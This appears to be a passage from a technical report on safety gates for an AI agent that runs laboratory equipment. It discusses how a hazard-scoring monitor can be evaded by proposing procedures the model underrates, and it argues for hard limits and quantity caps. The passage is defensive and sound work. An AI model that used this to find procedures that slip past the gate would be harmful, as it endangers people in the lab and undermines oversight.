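The gate should score the commands that the equipment will carry out, using reaction data that the laboratory controls, and ignore the agent's explanation. Then an attacker can't lower the score by arguing that a procedure is safe. But the attacker can still look for procedures that the hazard model underrates, and four of these among the 199 calibration proposals pass even the 108 °C gate. The laboratory should therefore rely only on the hard limits when it is under attack. If they stop 25 of the 40 kinds of unsafe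 proposal in the calibration set, an attacker can still use the other 15.

For that reason, any hazard that could injure someone needs a hard limit, and the gate should handle only hazards that the equipment can contain. A cap on the amount of material helps even when nobody has identified the hazard. At 2 moles per kilogram, the reaction in the running example releases 200 kJ in a one-kilogram batch and 0.2 kJ in a one-gram batch. Decomposition would add more heat, but a small vessel behind a blast shield is far more likely to withstand the release from a gram than from a kilogram. The laboratory can enforce the cap by loading only small amounts of reagent into the robot, and can raise it for a particular procedure once calorimetry has shown that the larger batch is safe.
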